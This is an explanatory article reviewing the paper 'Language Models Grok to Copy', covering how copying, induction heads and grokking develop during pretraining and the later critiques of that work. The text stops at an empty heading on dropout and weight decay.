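# "Language Models 'Grok' to Copy": the late development of copying during pretraining

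## Copying from context, grokking and induction heads

A language model can continue a passage by repeating text that appeared earlier in it. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), Lv, Xie and colleagues reported that small models acquire this ability late and suddenly. In their experiments, the error on the training text levelled off first, and accuracy on a copying test jumped only after the model had read about three times as much text. They likened this delay to grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. They based this comparison on the timing of the jump, its dependence on the number of training updates rather than the amount of text, and the order in which the parts of the network that do the copying form.

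Ang Lv, Ruobing Xie, Xingwu Sun, Zhanhui Kang and Rui Yan wrote "Language Models 'Grok' to Copy" while working at Renmin University of China, Wuhan University and the technology company Tencent. They released it as a preprint on 14 September 2024 and revised it on 6 February 2025. It appeared in April 2025 as a seven-page short paper at NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

### Pretraining

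Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model works through a large body of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, at every position. It assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in the models that Lv and colleagues trained. The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit of loss is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Spreading probability evenly over 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.4 nats, while giving the right token a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. Each one-nat drop in loss makes the right token about 2.7 times as probable. The training loss is the average of the losses at all positions in the training text.

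At each update step, the model processes one batch of text sequences, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and the batch size is the number of sequences per step. Lv and colleagues report a batch size of 64 sequences per GPU on eight GPUs, with up to 1,024 tokens per sequence, or roughly half a million tokens per update. Training progress can be measured in tokens processed or in updates made, and changing the batch size changes the number of tokens per update.

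During training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test each one separately. A curve of an ability over training plots the results of these tests, so researchers can only tell from it that a sudden jump happened between two consecutive checkpoints, not exactly when.

### Copying from the context

A language model's context is the text in its input when it predicts the next token. Context copying means reproducing part of that text to continue a passage. Suppose an email gives an order number near the top and ends with the words "your order number is". A model that copies well will supply the digits, even if that number never appeared in its training data. This differs from reciting memorized training text, which the model draws from its weights rather than its input.

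Lv and colleagues care about copying because two common uses of language models seem to depend on it. One is few-shot prompting, where the user gives the model several worked examples followed by an unfinished one to complete. They adopt an interpretation from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, that the model copies a pattern from the examples and completes it, allowing similar items in place of identical ones. The other use is retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system adds documents to the input and the model answers from them. The model has to find the relevant passage and reproduce it, sometimes with paraphrase or further reasoning.

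Ordinary text also gives a model many chances to copy. Documents repeat names, and code reuses variables. Godey and Artzi (2026) found in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular pretraining corpus, had occurred earlier in their context, with contexts of about 4,000 tokens. That figure overstates how much of the text requires copying, because it includes words like "the", which a model can often predict without looking back. Stronger evidence comes from their experiments with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to which they added an output component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. With ordinary full attention, the largest of these models reached the final loss of its unmodified counterpart 1.25 times faster. Among the standard benchmarks, the biggest gains were on LAMBADA, a test of predicting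 a passage's last word, which has often occurred earlier in the passage.

### Grokking

The word "grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something completely. It entered machine learning through *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and abstract algebra.

The best-known example from Power and colleagues is division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. Here *x*/*y* is the number that, when multiplied by *y*, leaves a remainder of *x* on division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97. Since *y* cannot be zero, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of them and used the rest for validation. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol,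 so the input didn't show that 49 follows 48, or even that the symbols were numbers. It had to infer the table's structure from the filled cells, much as one solves a Sudoku.

Accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 update steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations showed very little sign of generalization until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The validation loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell. While it was rising, the network in effect memorized the half of the equations it was trained on and grew more confident in wrong answers about the others.

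This was a deliberately extreme case. Power and colleagues ran it without weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, to show how late generalization can start. Weight decay is a form of regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a network from merely memorizing. Another is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize at all. Generalization does not always follow memorization. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to train on.

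Later work has kept the core of this description. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, divide the process into a memorization phase, a plateau and a generalization phase, and they state the difference between memorizing and generalizing formally. Let *f* be the true function, here modular division, and *h* the function that the network computes. Write L_train for the loss on the training examples and L_all for the loss over every possible input. A memorizing network has

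L_train(*h*) ≈ L_train(*f*), but L_all(*h*) ≫ L_all(*f*).

A memorizing network *h* matches the true function *f* on the training examples but does far worse on other inputs. In a generalizing network, the loss over all inputs is also close to that of the true function, L_all(*h*) ≈ L_all(*f*). Grokking is a sudden change from memorizing to generalizing after a long period in which neither the training loss nor L_all improves.

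Four conditions follow from this:

- **A fixed training set.** In the division experiment the network went through the same 4,656 equations over and over. At the batch size of 512 that Power and colleagues normally used, a million updates amount to about 110,000 passes.
- **Mastery of that set.** If the network is still making errors on its training examples, a late improvement elsewhere may be nothing more than slow learning.
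- **Held-out examples of the same task.** A random split of one table guarantees this. If the test poses a different task, a late rise could mean that the network took longer to learn that task, and the step from memorizing to generalizing need not come into it.
- **A delay.** The improvement on held-out examples has to come well after mastery, since in most machine learning the two go together.

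Lv and colleagues define grokking more briefly, as an abrupt improvement in generalization to a test set long after a model has overfitted. Their definition has the same conditions as the longer one, because overfitting already implies a finite training set that the model has mastered.

### Induction heads

These language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that represents the token there, and each layer adds information to that list. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds information from the positions with the most weight, which is called "attending" to those positions.

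An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Take the sequence A B ... A, where A and B stand for any two tokens and the model must now predict what follows the second A. Two heads in different layers cooperate:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At B's position it therefore picks up A, and it writes into B's representation the equivalent of "preceded by A".
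2. In a later layer, at the second A, the induction head compares the current token with those labels. The label at B's position matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies what it finds. It raises the model's score for B as the next token, and B becomes more probable.

Because the later head reads what the earlier one wrote, the circuit normally needs at least two layers. It works for any A and B, even a pair the model has never seen in training, as long as the pair has already occurred once in the context. A table of common word pairs, by contrast, could help a model predict "York" after "New" but not continue an unseen pair. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction circuit favours "sat", and then each following token of the sentence in turn.

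Olsson and colleagues use this generality to test for induction heads. They feed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of English is no help. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). They defined the heads by behaviour because tracing the mechanism through the weights of a large model was too hard. The mechanism can also vary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they saw signs of a second version that finds B by its position instead of by a label. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, likewise define induction heads by copying behaviour. The heads are now a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by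 its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, has three case studies on them.

### The phase change early in training

Research on when models learn to copy builds on a study by Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through pretraining. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using their context, and the otherwise smooth loss curve showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues called this transition a phase change.

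To measure the use of context, Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative because later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict, and a more negative score means more benefit from context. They mostly report it without the minus sign. It was under 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 afterwards, where it stayed for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

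"In-context learning" can also mean the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which a model's score does not necessarily reflect. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore rename the score "token-loss difference". They also reverse the subtraction, so that higher is better.

Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. The last piece of "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, became much easier to predict. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before and the model now predicted "Dursley" again. A mechanism that continues repeated patterns would produce both changes.

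It is less certain how much of the improvement the heads cause, and the answer depends on the model. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads at test time in small attention-only models and found that almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the circuit. One-layer models, which normally show no phase change, then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. For small models that also contain multilayer perceptrons, the other standard component of a transformer layer, there is good causal evidence that induction heads contribute, but weaker evidence that they account for most of the effect.

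"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no removal experiments for its large models, so its evidence there is mainly correlational, with as few as 15 checkpoints over a whole training run. Induction heads and the in-context learning score could rise together because both depend on something else, such as the model's first success in combining heads across layers. The flat score after the heads form is also ambiguous. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so keeping loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower may require mechanisms that did not exist when the score first levelled off.

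## The delayed rise in copying accuracy, and whether it is grokking

### The model and the copying test

Lv and colleagues trained small transformers with the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open language models. Each model has 162 million parameters and 12 layers, with 12 attention heads per layer. The training text was 40 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the original Llama models' training data. Unless they state otherwise, they average their results over three models trained from different random seeds.

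Lv and colleagues give the learning rate as 0.1 with AdamW, a standard optimization algorithm, which is far above usual values. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used a rate 200 times smaller, 0.0005, for a Llama-style model of 130 million parameters. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so a model of this kind would be unlikely to train at all at 0.1. The number is probably a misprint, although the conference's record of Lv and colleagues' paper lists no correction. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the true value, because the learning rate affects when copying appears.

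To test copying, Lv and colleagues wrote 500 items. Each item starts with 50 sequences of random tokens joined into one string. Each sequence has a unique 12-token prefix and a unique 6-token suffix. The item then repeats the prefix of one sequence, and the model has to continue with the matching suffix. In their example, the repeated prefix is 94071d6780d7 and the correct continuation is ba717e. The input is a little over 900 tokens long, so it fits in the model's 1,024-token context. Lv and colleagues test the model on every fifth sequence and average the results, so a model that could copy only from the end of its input would score poorly.

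Random tokens prevent the model from guessing the answer from its knowledge of language. The test's difficulty depends on how many different tokens it uses. If they come from the full vocabulary of 32,000, each token has less than a 3% chance of occurring elsewhere in the item, and an induction head that matches only the current token will nearly always find the right place. The printed example uses only the 16 hexadecimal characters. If the real items do too, each character occurs about 56 times, and the model has to match several preceding tokens. The simplest induction head cannot do that, so success on the test could come well after the first induction heads form.

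Passing the test also doesn't show that a model can copy reliably in general. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that even frontier models fail to exactly reproduce some strings that fit well within their context windows. It attributes the failures to a shortcut, in which the model finds its place by matching nearby text instead of tracking its position in the string. That shortcut is enough to pass the test by Lv and colleagues, because no prefix occurs in two sequences.

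### The result

The training loss stabilized after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. These figures are all multiples of five billion, so the timings are approximate. Lv and colleagues take the stable loss as a sign that the model had fitted its training distribution, and they compare the later surge to the late jump in test accuracy in grokking. In their conclusion, they call the development of copying "a special grokking".

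The surge also came later than the phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They used different models, training settings and measures, any of which could explain the gap.

### Whether the result fits the definition

In grokking, a model masters a fixed training set and, after a delay, generalizes to held-out examples of the same task. The copying result has a delay, but it is much shorter than in the division experiment by Power and colleagues, where the network needed roughly a thousand times as many updates to generalize as to fit its training equations. In the copying experiment, the model had read about three times as much text when accuracy rose sharply as when the loss levelled off.

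The other conditions are harder to meet. Power and colleagues trained their network repeatedly on the same equations, while Lv and colleagues describe training in a single pass over the text. In a single pass, each batch contains text the model has not yet learned from, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen text of the same kind. The large gap between training and held-out performance that marks a memorizing network is therefore unlikely to develop.

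A stable training loss doesn't show that a model has mastered its training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models in pretraining usually underfit their data. A model with 162 million parameters can start improving more slowly while it still predicts much of its training text badly. The average loss can also hide changes in a single skill. If copying matters for one token in a hundred and the loss on those tokens falls by one nat, the average falls by only 0.01 nats, which is too little to see on an ordinary plot.

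Du and colleagues suggest a looser link to grokking, in which a model first masters one pattern in its training set rather than the whole set. Pretraining text is a mixture, and a model may already fit some patterns in it, such as addition, while it underfits the whole. For copying, this would mean that the model first mastered the copying needed to predict its training text and only later generalized to other text.

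But the copying test uses strings of random tokens, which are very unlike most of the training text. In the division experiment, the training and test sets came from a random split of the same kind of equations. The late rise in copying accuracy could mean that the model needed longer to learn an unfamiliar task, with no earlier stage of memorization.

### A possible reply from the in-context learning score

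The early phase change suggests a possible reply to this objection. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the in-context learning score levelled off by about 5 billion tokens. If the models of Lv and colleagues developed similarly, they may have mastered copying on ordinary text by the time their training loss stabilized. The surge at 15 billion tokens would then have occurred because the models could finally apply that skill to unfamiliar strings.

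The score only partly supports that. Olsson and colleagues warned that a flat score can hide changing mechanisms, and noted that it does not isolate specific behaviours. A model can get better at predicting the 500th token by copying, but also by working out the text's topic or style. Later evidence that the score mostly tracks exact copying makes the reply more plausible, but a plateau shows only that the advantage stopped growing. A model that copied half of the repeated names in its training text could also have a steady score.

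A more direct check would score the same checkpoints in the same way on repeated passages of ordinary text. If the model completed those passages accurately by 5 billion tokens but the random strings only at 15 billion, the claim that copying spreads from familiar to unfamiliar text after a delay would be much stronger. Even then, the usual definition of grokking does not involve a change in the kind of text. The current result resembles grokking in its timing but does not meet the usual definition or the one Lv and colleagues give, which requires that a model has overfitted.

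### Whether the scoring creates the jump

The model gets credit for an answer only if it copies the whole suffix. This kind of scoring can make gradual learning look sudden. If each of the six tokens is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁶:

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all six are right |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07% |
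| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 74% |

On a test of 500 items, a model at 0.3 would on average get fewer than one item right and would look unable to copy. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 25 percentage points to the score, and from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 47.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. It assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with model size, so the probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly. Accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is then about *p* to the power *L*, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), falls gradually.

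Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by having the models add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. Larger models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly when the score required a fully correct answer. The same outputs improved steadily when scored by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also examined abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade of either 1 or 0.

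Other researchers dispute how far this explanation goes:

- *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already compared metrics on three BIG-Bench tasks and found sudden gains even where a metric gave partial credit. It left out a task called "repeat copy logic", on the grounds that only exact match makes sense when a model has to manipulate words from its input.
- *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that token edit distance is a poor measure of progress on exact-string tasks. On a word-unscrambling task, it correlated only weakly with exact match.
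- Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss. On two multiple-choice exams, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, also began to improve around there. A third measure, the Brier score, was already improving at higher losses, though Du and colleagues argue that this does not always mean better performance on the task.
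- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would fall below it, despite the obvious jump at the end.

These replies show that some jumps remain after a change of metric, but not whether the jump in copying would. Exact match is the right measure for someone who wants an order number copied correctly, since five correct digits out of six are little use. But it is a poor guide to when the model began to learn, and the loss on the six suffix tokens at each checkpoint would be a better one.

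The *p*⁶ calculation probably overstates the distortion. It assumes that the model gets each token right or wrong independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is not true, and copying clearly violates this assumption. Once a model has found the right sequence, each further token is comparatively easy, and if it has started in the wrong sequence, the rest of its answer will probably be wrong. If all six tokens were always right or wrong together, the score would equal *p* and the scoring would add no sharpness. The actual score presumably lies between *p* and *p*⁶.

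All-or-nothing scoring could therefore explain much of the sharpness, but not the whole delay. If single-token accuracy had stopped improving when the training loss levelled off, whole-answer accuracy would have levelled off too. The model's copying must therefore still have improved between 10 and 15 billion tokens. The scoring may have made that improvement seem to start later than it did. Aoyama and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, with top-choice accuracy rising slightly later than other measures of induction.

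### Later studies of grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) call Lv and colleagues' model, data and copying task remote from practical use. They studied OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They tested ten checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and specialized knowledge, with 10,000 pretraining samples and 10,000 test samples in each domain.

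Li and colleagues had to change the definition of grokking. They count a training sample as memorized once its loss is low and stays close to its final value, and they define grokking as a surge in performance on related benchmark questions long after that point. They concede that a model that goes through its training data only about once can reach a low loss on text it has not yet seen, so "memorized" no longer implies repeated exposure.

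They report "local" grokking rather than a single moment at which the model had memorized most of its data and then generalized. Different groups of training samples reached a stable loss at different times, and performance on matching test questions rose later. This delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. The routes that samples took through the subnetworks became more alike after their losses had levelled off, and this similarity tracked benchmark accuracy much more closely than training or validation loss did.

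The method may make the jumps look cleaner than they are. Li and colleagues concentrate on test questions that the model answers correctly at every checkpoint from some point onward, and they group these questions by the checkpoint at which that begins. The grouping itself therefore produces part of the rise in each group's curve at that checkpoint. They also pair test groups with training groups by similarity of meaning, which does not show that a particular training group caused the later improvement.

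Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. They further object that Li and colleagues defined grokking through the training loss, without a validation split. They note that the copying study does not directly adapt the usual division into training and validation examples either.

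Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute for that division from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, they extracted the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the context needed to judge it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, the pair went into the exposed group, and otherwise into the unexposed group.

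They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on C4, a corpus of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps between the exposed group reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed group doing so. To check whether group size alone could produce it, they divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and measured the lag each time. They counted a lag as significant if fewer than 5% of random splits were likely to match it. The main results come from three training runs of the 60-million-parameter model:

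| Grammatical phenomenon | Lag in steps, by run | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, first set | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, first set | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, second set | 300, 900, 80% not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Raising with "there" ("There is soon to be...") | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

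A sixth set, also on determiner–noun agreement, had no lag in any run, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. Only these six of BLiMP's 67 sets met the selection criteria, which included requiring that the model learn the contrast neither too early nor too late to measure a lag. Muckatira and colleagues also tracked the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, a continuous measure. For most phenomena, this difference generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so right-or-wrong scoring alone does not explain the transitions.

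The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but they don't control for how common the words are. Phrases that occur word for word in web text probably contain more familiar words, and a model could learn those pairs sooner without having memorized the phrases. The exposed group also includes phrases that first appeared late in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had reached 80% on the group as a whole. Muckatira and colleagues compare seen and unseen examples, which the copying study does not. But their lag occurs while the model is still rapidly learning its training text, with training loss falling from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. In the copying study, the surge came after the loss had levelled off.

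## Update steps, data and regularization: what sets the time at which copying appears

### The batch-size experiment

At a fixed batch size, update steps and tokens rise together, so a single training run can't show which of them sets the time at which copying appears. Lv and colleagues therefore trained two more models from the same initial weights and at the same learning rate, with 32 and 128 sequences per GPU instead of 64. All three models could copy after about 38,000 update steps. With eight GPUs and 1,024 tokens per sequence, they had read very different amounts of text by then:

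| Sequences per GPU | Sequences per update | Tokens per update | Tokens after 38,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 262,144 | 10 billion |
| 64 | 512 | 524,288 | 20 billion |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 40 billion |

Models with different batch sizes had similar training losses after the same number of tokens, but those with smaller batches had made more updates and copied better. Lv and colleagues suggest that training on the same text in more, smaller batches may help a model develop abilities that its training loss does not reflect.

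The figure of 38,000 updates fits loosely with the paper's main experiment, where copying surged at 15 billion tokens, or about 28,600 updates. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since the paper elsewhere equates 4,000 updates with 1.85 billion tokens. That is about 460,000 tokens per update, which would put 38,000 updates at 17.6 billion tokens. The paper also gives no accuracy threshold for being able to copy. The model with the largest batch would run out of its 40 billion training tokens at almost exactly 38,000 updates, so the number may only mark the last point at which all three models could be compared. Still, the models copied about equally well after the same number of updates despite a fourfold difference in how much text they had seen, so updates predicted copying much better than tokens did.

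### Data quantity and the speed of grokking

This experiment supports the second of their three arguments, which runs as follows:

1. The speed of grokking does not depend on the amount of training data.
2. The speed at which copying develops does not depend on the number of tokens.
3. The development of copying therefore resembles grokking.

The claim about grokking conflicts with the original experiments. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, using different fractions of the full table of equations. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. The time needed to fit the training equations did not grow in this way, so the delay between fitting them and generalizing, which defines grokking, shrank as the training set grew.

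Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the same for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network processed its whole training set at every update. It generalized after about 10,000 updates when trained on 30% of the possible sums, immediately with 60% or more, and not within 40,000 updates with 20% or less. The absolute number of examples mattered too. The delay disappeared when they kept the fraction at 30% but raised the modulus to 401, which increased the training set from about 3,800 sums to 48,000. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, a 2026 analysis of 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalize depended more steeply on the data fraction than on model width, learning rate or weight decay.

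Lv and colleagues base their claim on *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), by Wang, Yue and colleagues. That study used invented facts about entities and their relations. Some were atomic, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964". Others were inferred by chaining two atomic facts, like "Barack's wife is born in 1964". The model trained on the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, and was tested on completing inferred facts it had not seen. In one run, it fitted its training facts after about 14,000 updates, but its test accuracy had not yet passed 9.2%. Test accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many updates.

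Wang and colleagues then found that raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts made generalization faster. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on the test before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed enlarged the training set but left the gap between the training and test curves about the same. They concluded that grokking depends on the distribution of the data rather than its size.

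However, they measured that gap in epochs, or passes through the training set. For *N* training examples and a batch size of *B*, the number of updates in *E* epochs is

updates = *E* × *N* / *B*.

Wang and colleagues kept the batch size *B* at 512 and found that the number of epochs *E* needed to generalize stayed roughly constant as the number of training examples *N* grew. A model with twice the data therefore needed about twice as many updates and processed twice as many examples before it generalized. Lv and colleagues changed *B* during a single pass through the text and found that the number of updates before copying appeared stayed constant. The grokking result from Wang and colleagues does not predict this result for copying.

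A difference between the tasks may explain why more data sped up grokking in modular addition but not with the invented facts. Each new entity brings new atomic facts, which the model must store even if it has already learned to chain facts. Addition modulo 113 has one rule, so extra sums make memorizing harder without making the rule harder to learn. Copying resembles addition in this respect, because the same induction mechanism works for any pair of tokens. If copying were a case of grokking, one might expect more data to make it appear sooner.

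Nanda and colleagues also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, generating new examples at every step instead of using a fixed training set. The network's loss fell in sudden drops, but they did not count this as grokking because the training and test losses coincided. When they used only 700 examples, a clear gap opened between the two losses. Pretraining in a single pass is much closer to the version with new examples.

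### A formula for the emergence of induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues measured more directly how batch size affects the timing of induction heads. They trained models with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and a range of context lengths, and added six models from Pythia, a public family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For 35 models in all, they fitted

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of updates before induction heads begin to emerge, *B* is the number of sequences per update and *C* is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The number of tokens read by that point is *U* × *B* × *C*, or e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38.

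Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of updates by about 23% and raises the number of tokens by about 55%, whereas Lv and colleagues found that the number of updates stayed constant.

The two results may still be compatible, because the effect of batch size levels off. If the logarithms in their table are base 10, Aoyama and colleagues measured emergence at about 3,200 updates with a batch of 16, 970 with a batch of 128 and 810 with a batch of 512, all at a context length of 1,024. Increasing the batch from 16 to 128 cut the number of updates by 70%, but increasing it from 128 to 512 cut the number by only 16%, compared with the 40% that the formula predicts. Lv and colleagues used total batch sizes of 256 to 1,024 sequences, mostly in or beyond this flatter range.

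### Critical batch size

Aoyama and colleagues compare this levelling off to a known effect in training that has nothing to do with grokking. Each update moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A single batch gives only a noisy estimate of that direction, and larger batches give better estimates. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a measure of this noise, the gradient noise scale, written here as *B*_noise. According to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024), an improvement that takes one step with a noise-free gradient takes

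1 + *B*_noise / *B*

steps with a batch size of *B*. Multiplying by *B* gives the number of sequences processed, *B* + *B*_noise. If batches are much smaller than the noise scale, doubling them nearly halves the number of steps, and the amount of text hardly changes. If they are much larger, the number of steps hardly changes and the amount of text nearly doubles. The critical batch size lies between these two regimes.

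Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, define it as the batch size up to which the loss follows roughly the same course per token, provided that the learning rate is adjusted to match. In models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens. That is as much text as 16,384 of the shorter sequences that Lv and colleagues used. The table below applies the formula to their batch sizes, with that value as one noise scale and an arbitrary small value, 64, as the other:

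| Sequences per update | Steps needed if *B*_noise = 64 | Steps needed if *B*_noise = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 65 |
| 512 | 1.13 | 33 |
| 1,024 | 1.06 | 17 |

Copying matched the middle column of the table, appearing after a nearly constant number of steps, while the training loss matched the right-hand column. Critical batch size can explain both results only if copying has a much smaller noise scale than the loss as a whole. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size only for the loss. They also found that the noise scale can underestimate the critical batch size by orders of magnitude, so the table only illustrates the principle. The explanation fits the first induction heads better than the later surge in copying, because those heads form early in training, when the critical batch size is still small.

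### When the first induction heads should have formed

For the main copying experiment, which used a batch of 512 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to emerge after roughly 780 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. The surge in copying came after 15 billion tokens, more than 35 times as much text. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for how often a model correctly predicts the next token of a repeated random sequence, a measure closer to the copying test. That formula gives about 1,200 updates, or 0.6 billion tokens.

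This calculation extends the formula to models with a different architecture, training text and learning rate. The predicted dates also fall within the first 2,000 updates, a warmup period in which Lv and colleagues gradually raised the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues used a much shorter warmup, about 19 updates at this batch size and context length. A slow warmup could delay induction heads, but Lv and colleagues' warmup ended after about 1 billion tokens, so it can't by itself explain a delay until 15 billion. The surge probably reflects some later improvement, such as stronger heads or better matching of long prefixes. If so, a formula for the first induction heads need not apply to it.

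### Learning rate and "optimization intensity"

Lv and colleagues also varied the learning rate while keeping the batch size at 64 per GPU. With a higher rate, copying appeared earlier and became more accurate. They propose that copying emerges once training reaches a certain "optimization intensity", which depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, but they do not define this quantity further.

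The simplest measure of progress toward copying would be the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. With AdamW, step size depends on the learning rate and very little on the batch size. If copying requires the weights to move a certain distance, it will appear after a similar number of updates at any batch size, as long as the learning rate stays the same and gradient noise is not the main obstacle.

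The constant number of updates may therefore also depend on holding the learning rate fixed. Merrill and colleagues recommend raising it with the square root of the batch size for optimizers of this type, or by about 41% for each doubling. Since a higher learning rate makes copying appear earlier, a model trained with a larger batch and a learning rate raised this way would probably need fewer than 38,000 updates.

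Grokking depends on the learning rate in a similar way. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the same relation but finds that it fails at very low learning rates. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits a weaker dependence, in which doubling the learning rate shortens the time to generalize by about 30%.

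The effect of learning rate is a better parallel between grokking and copying than the claim about data quantity. But raising the learning rate speeds up many kinds of learning until training becomes unstable, so the parallel is not specific to grokking. Grokking's dependence on weight decay is more distinctive, and Lv and colleagues' regularization experiments are relevant to it.

### Dropout and weight decay

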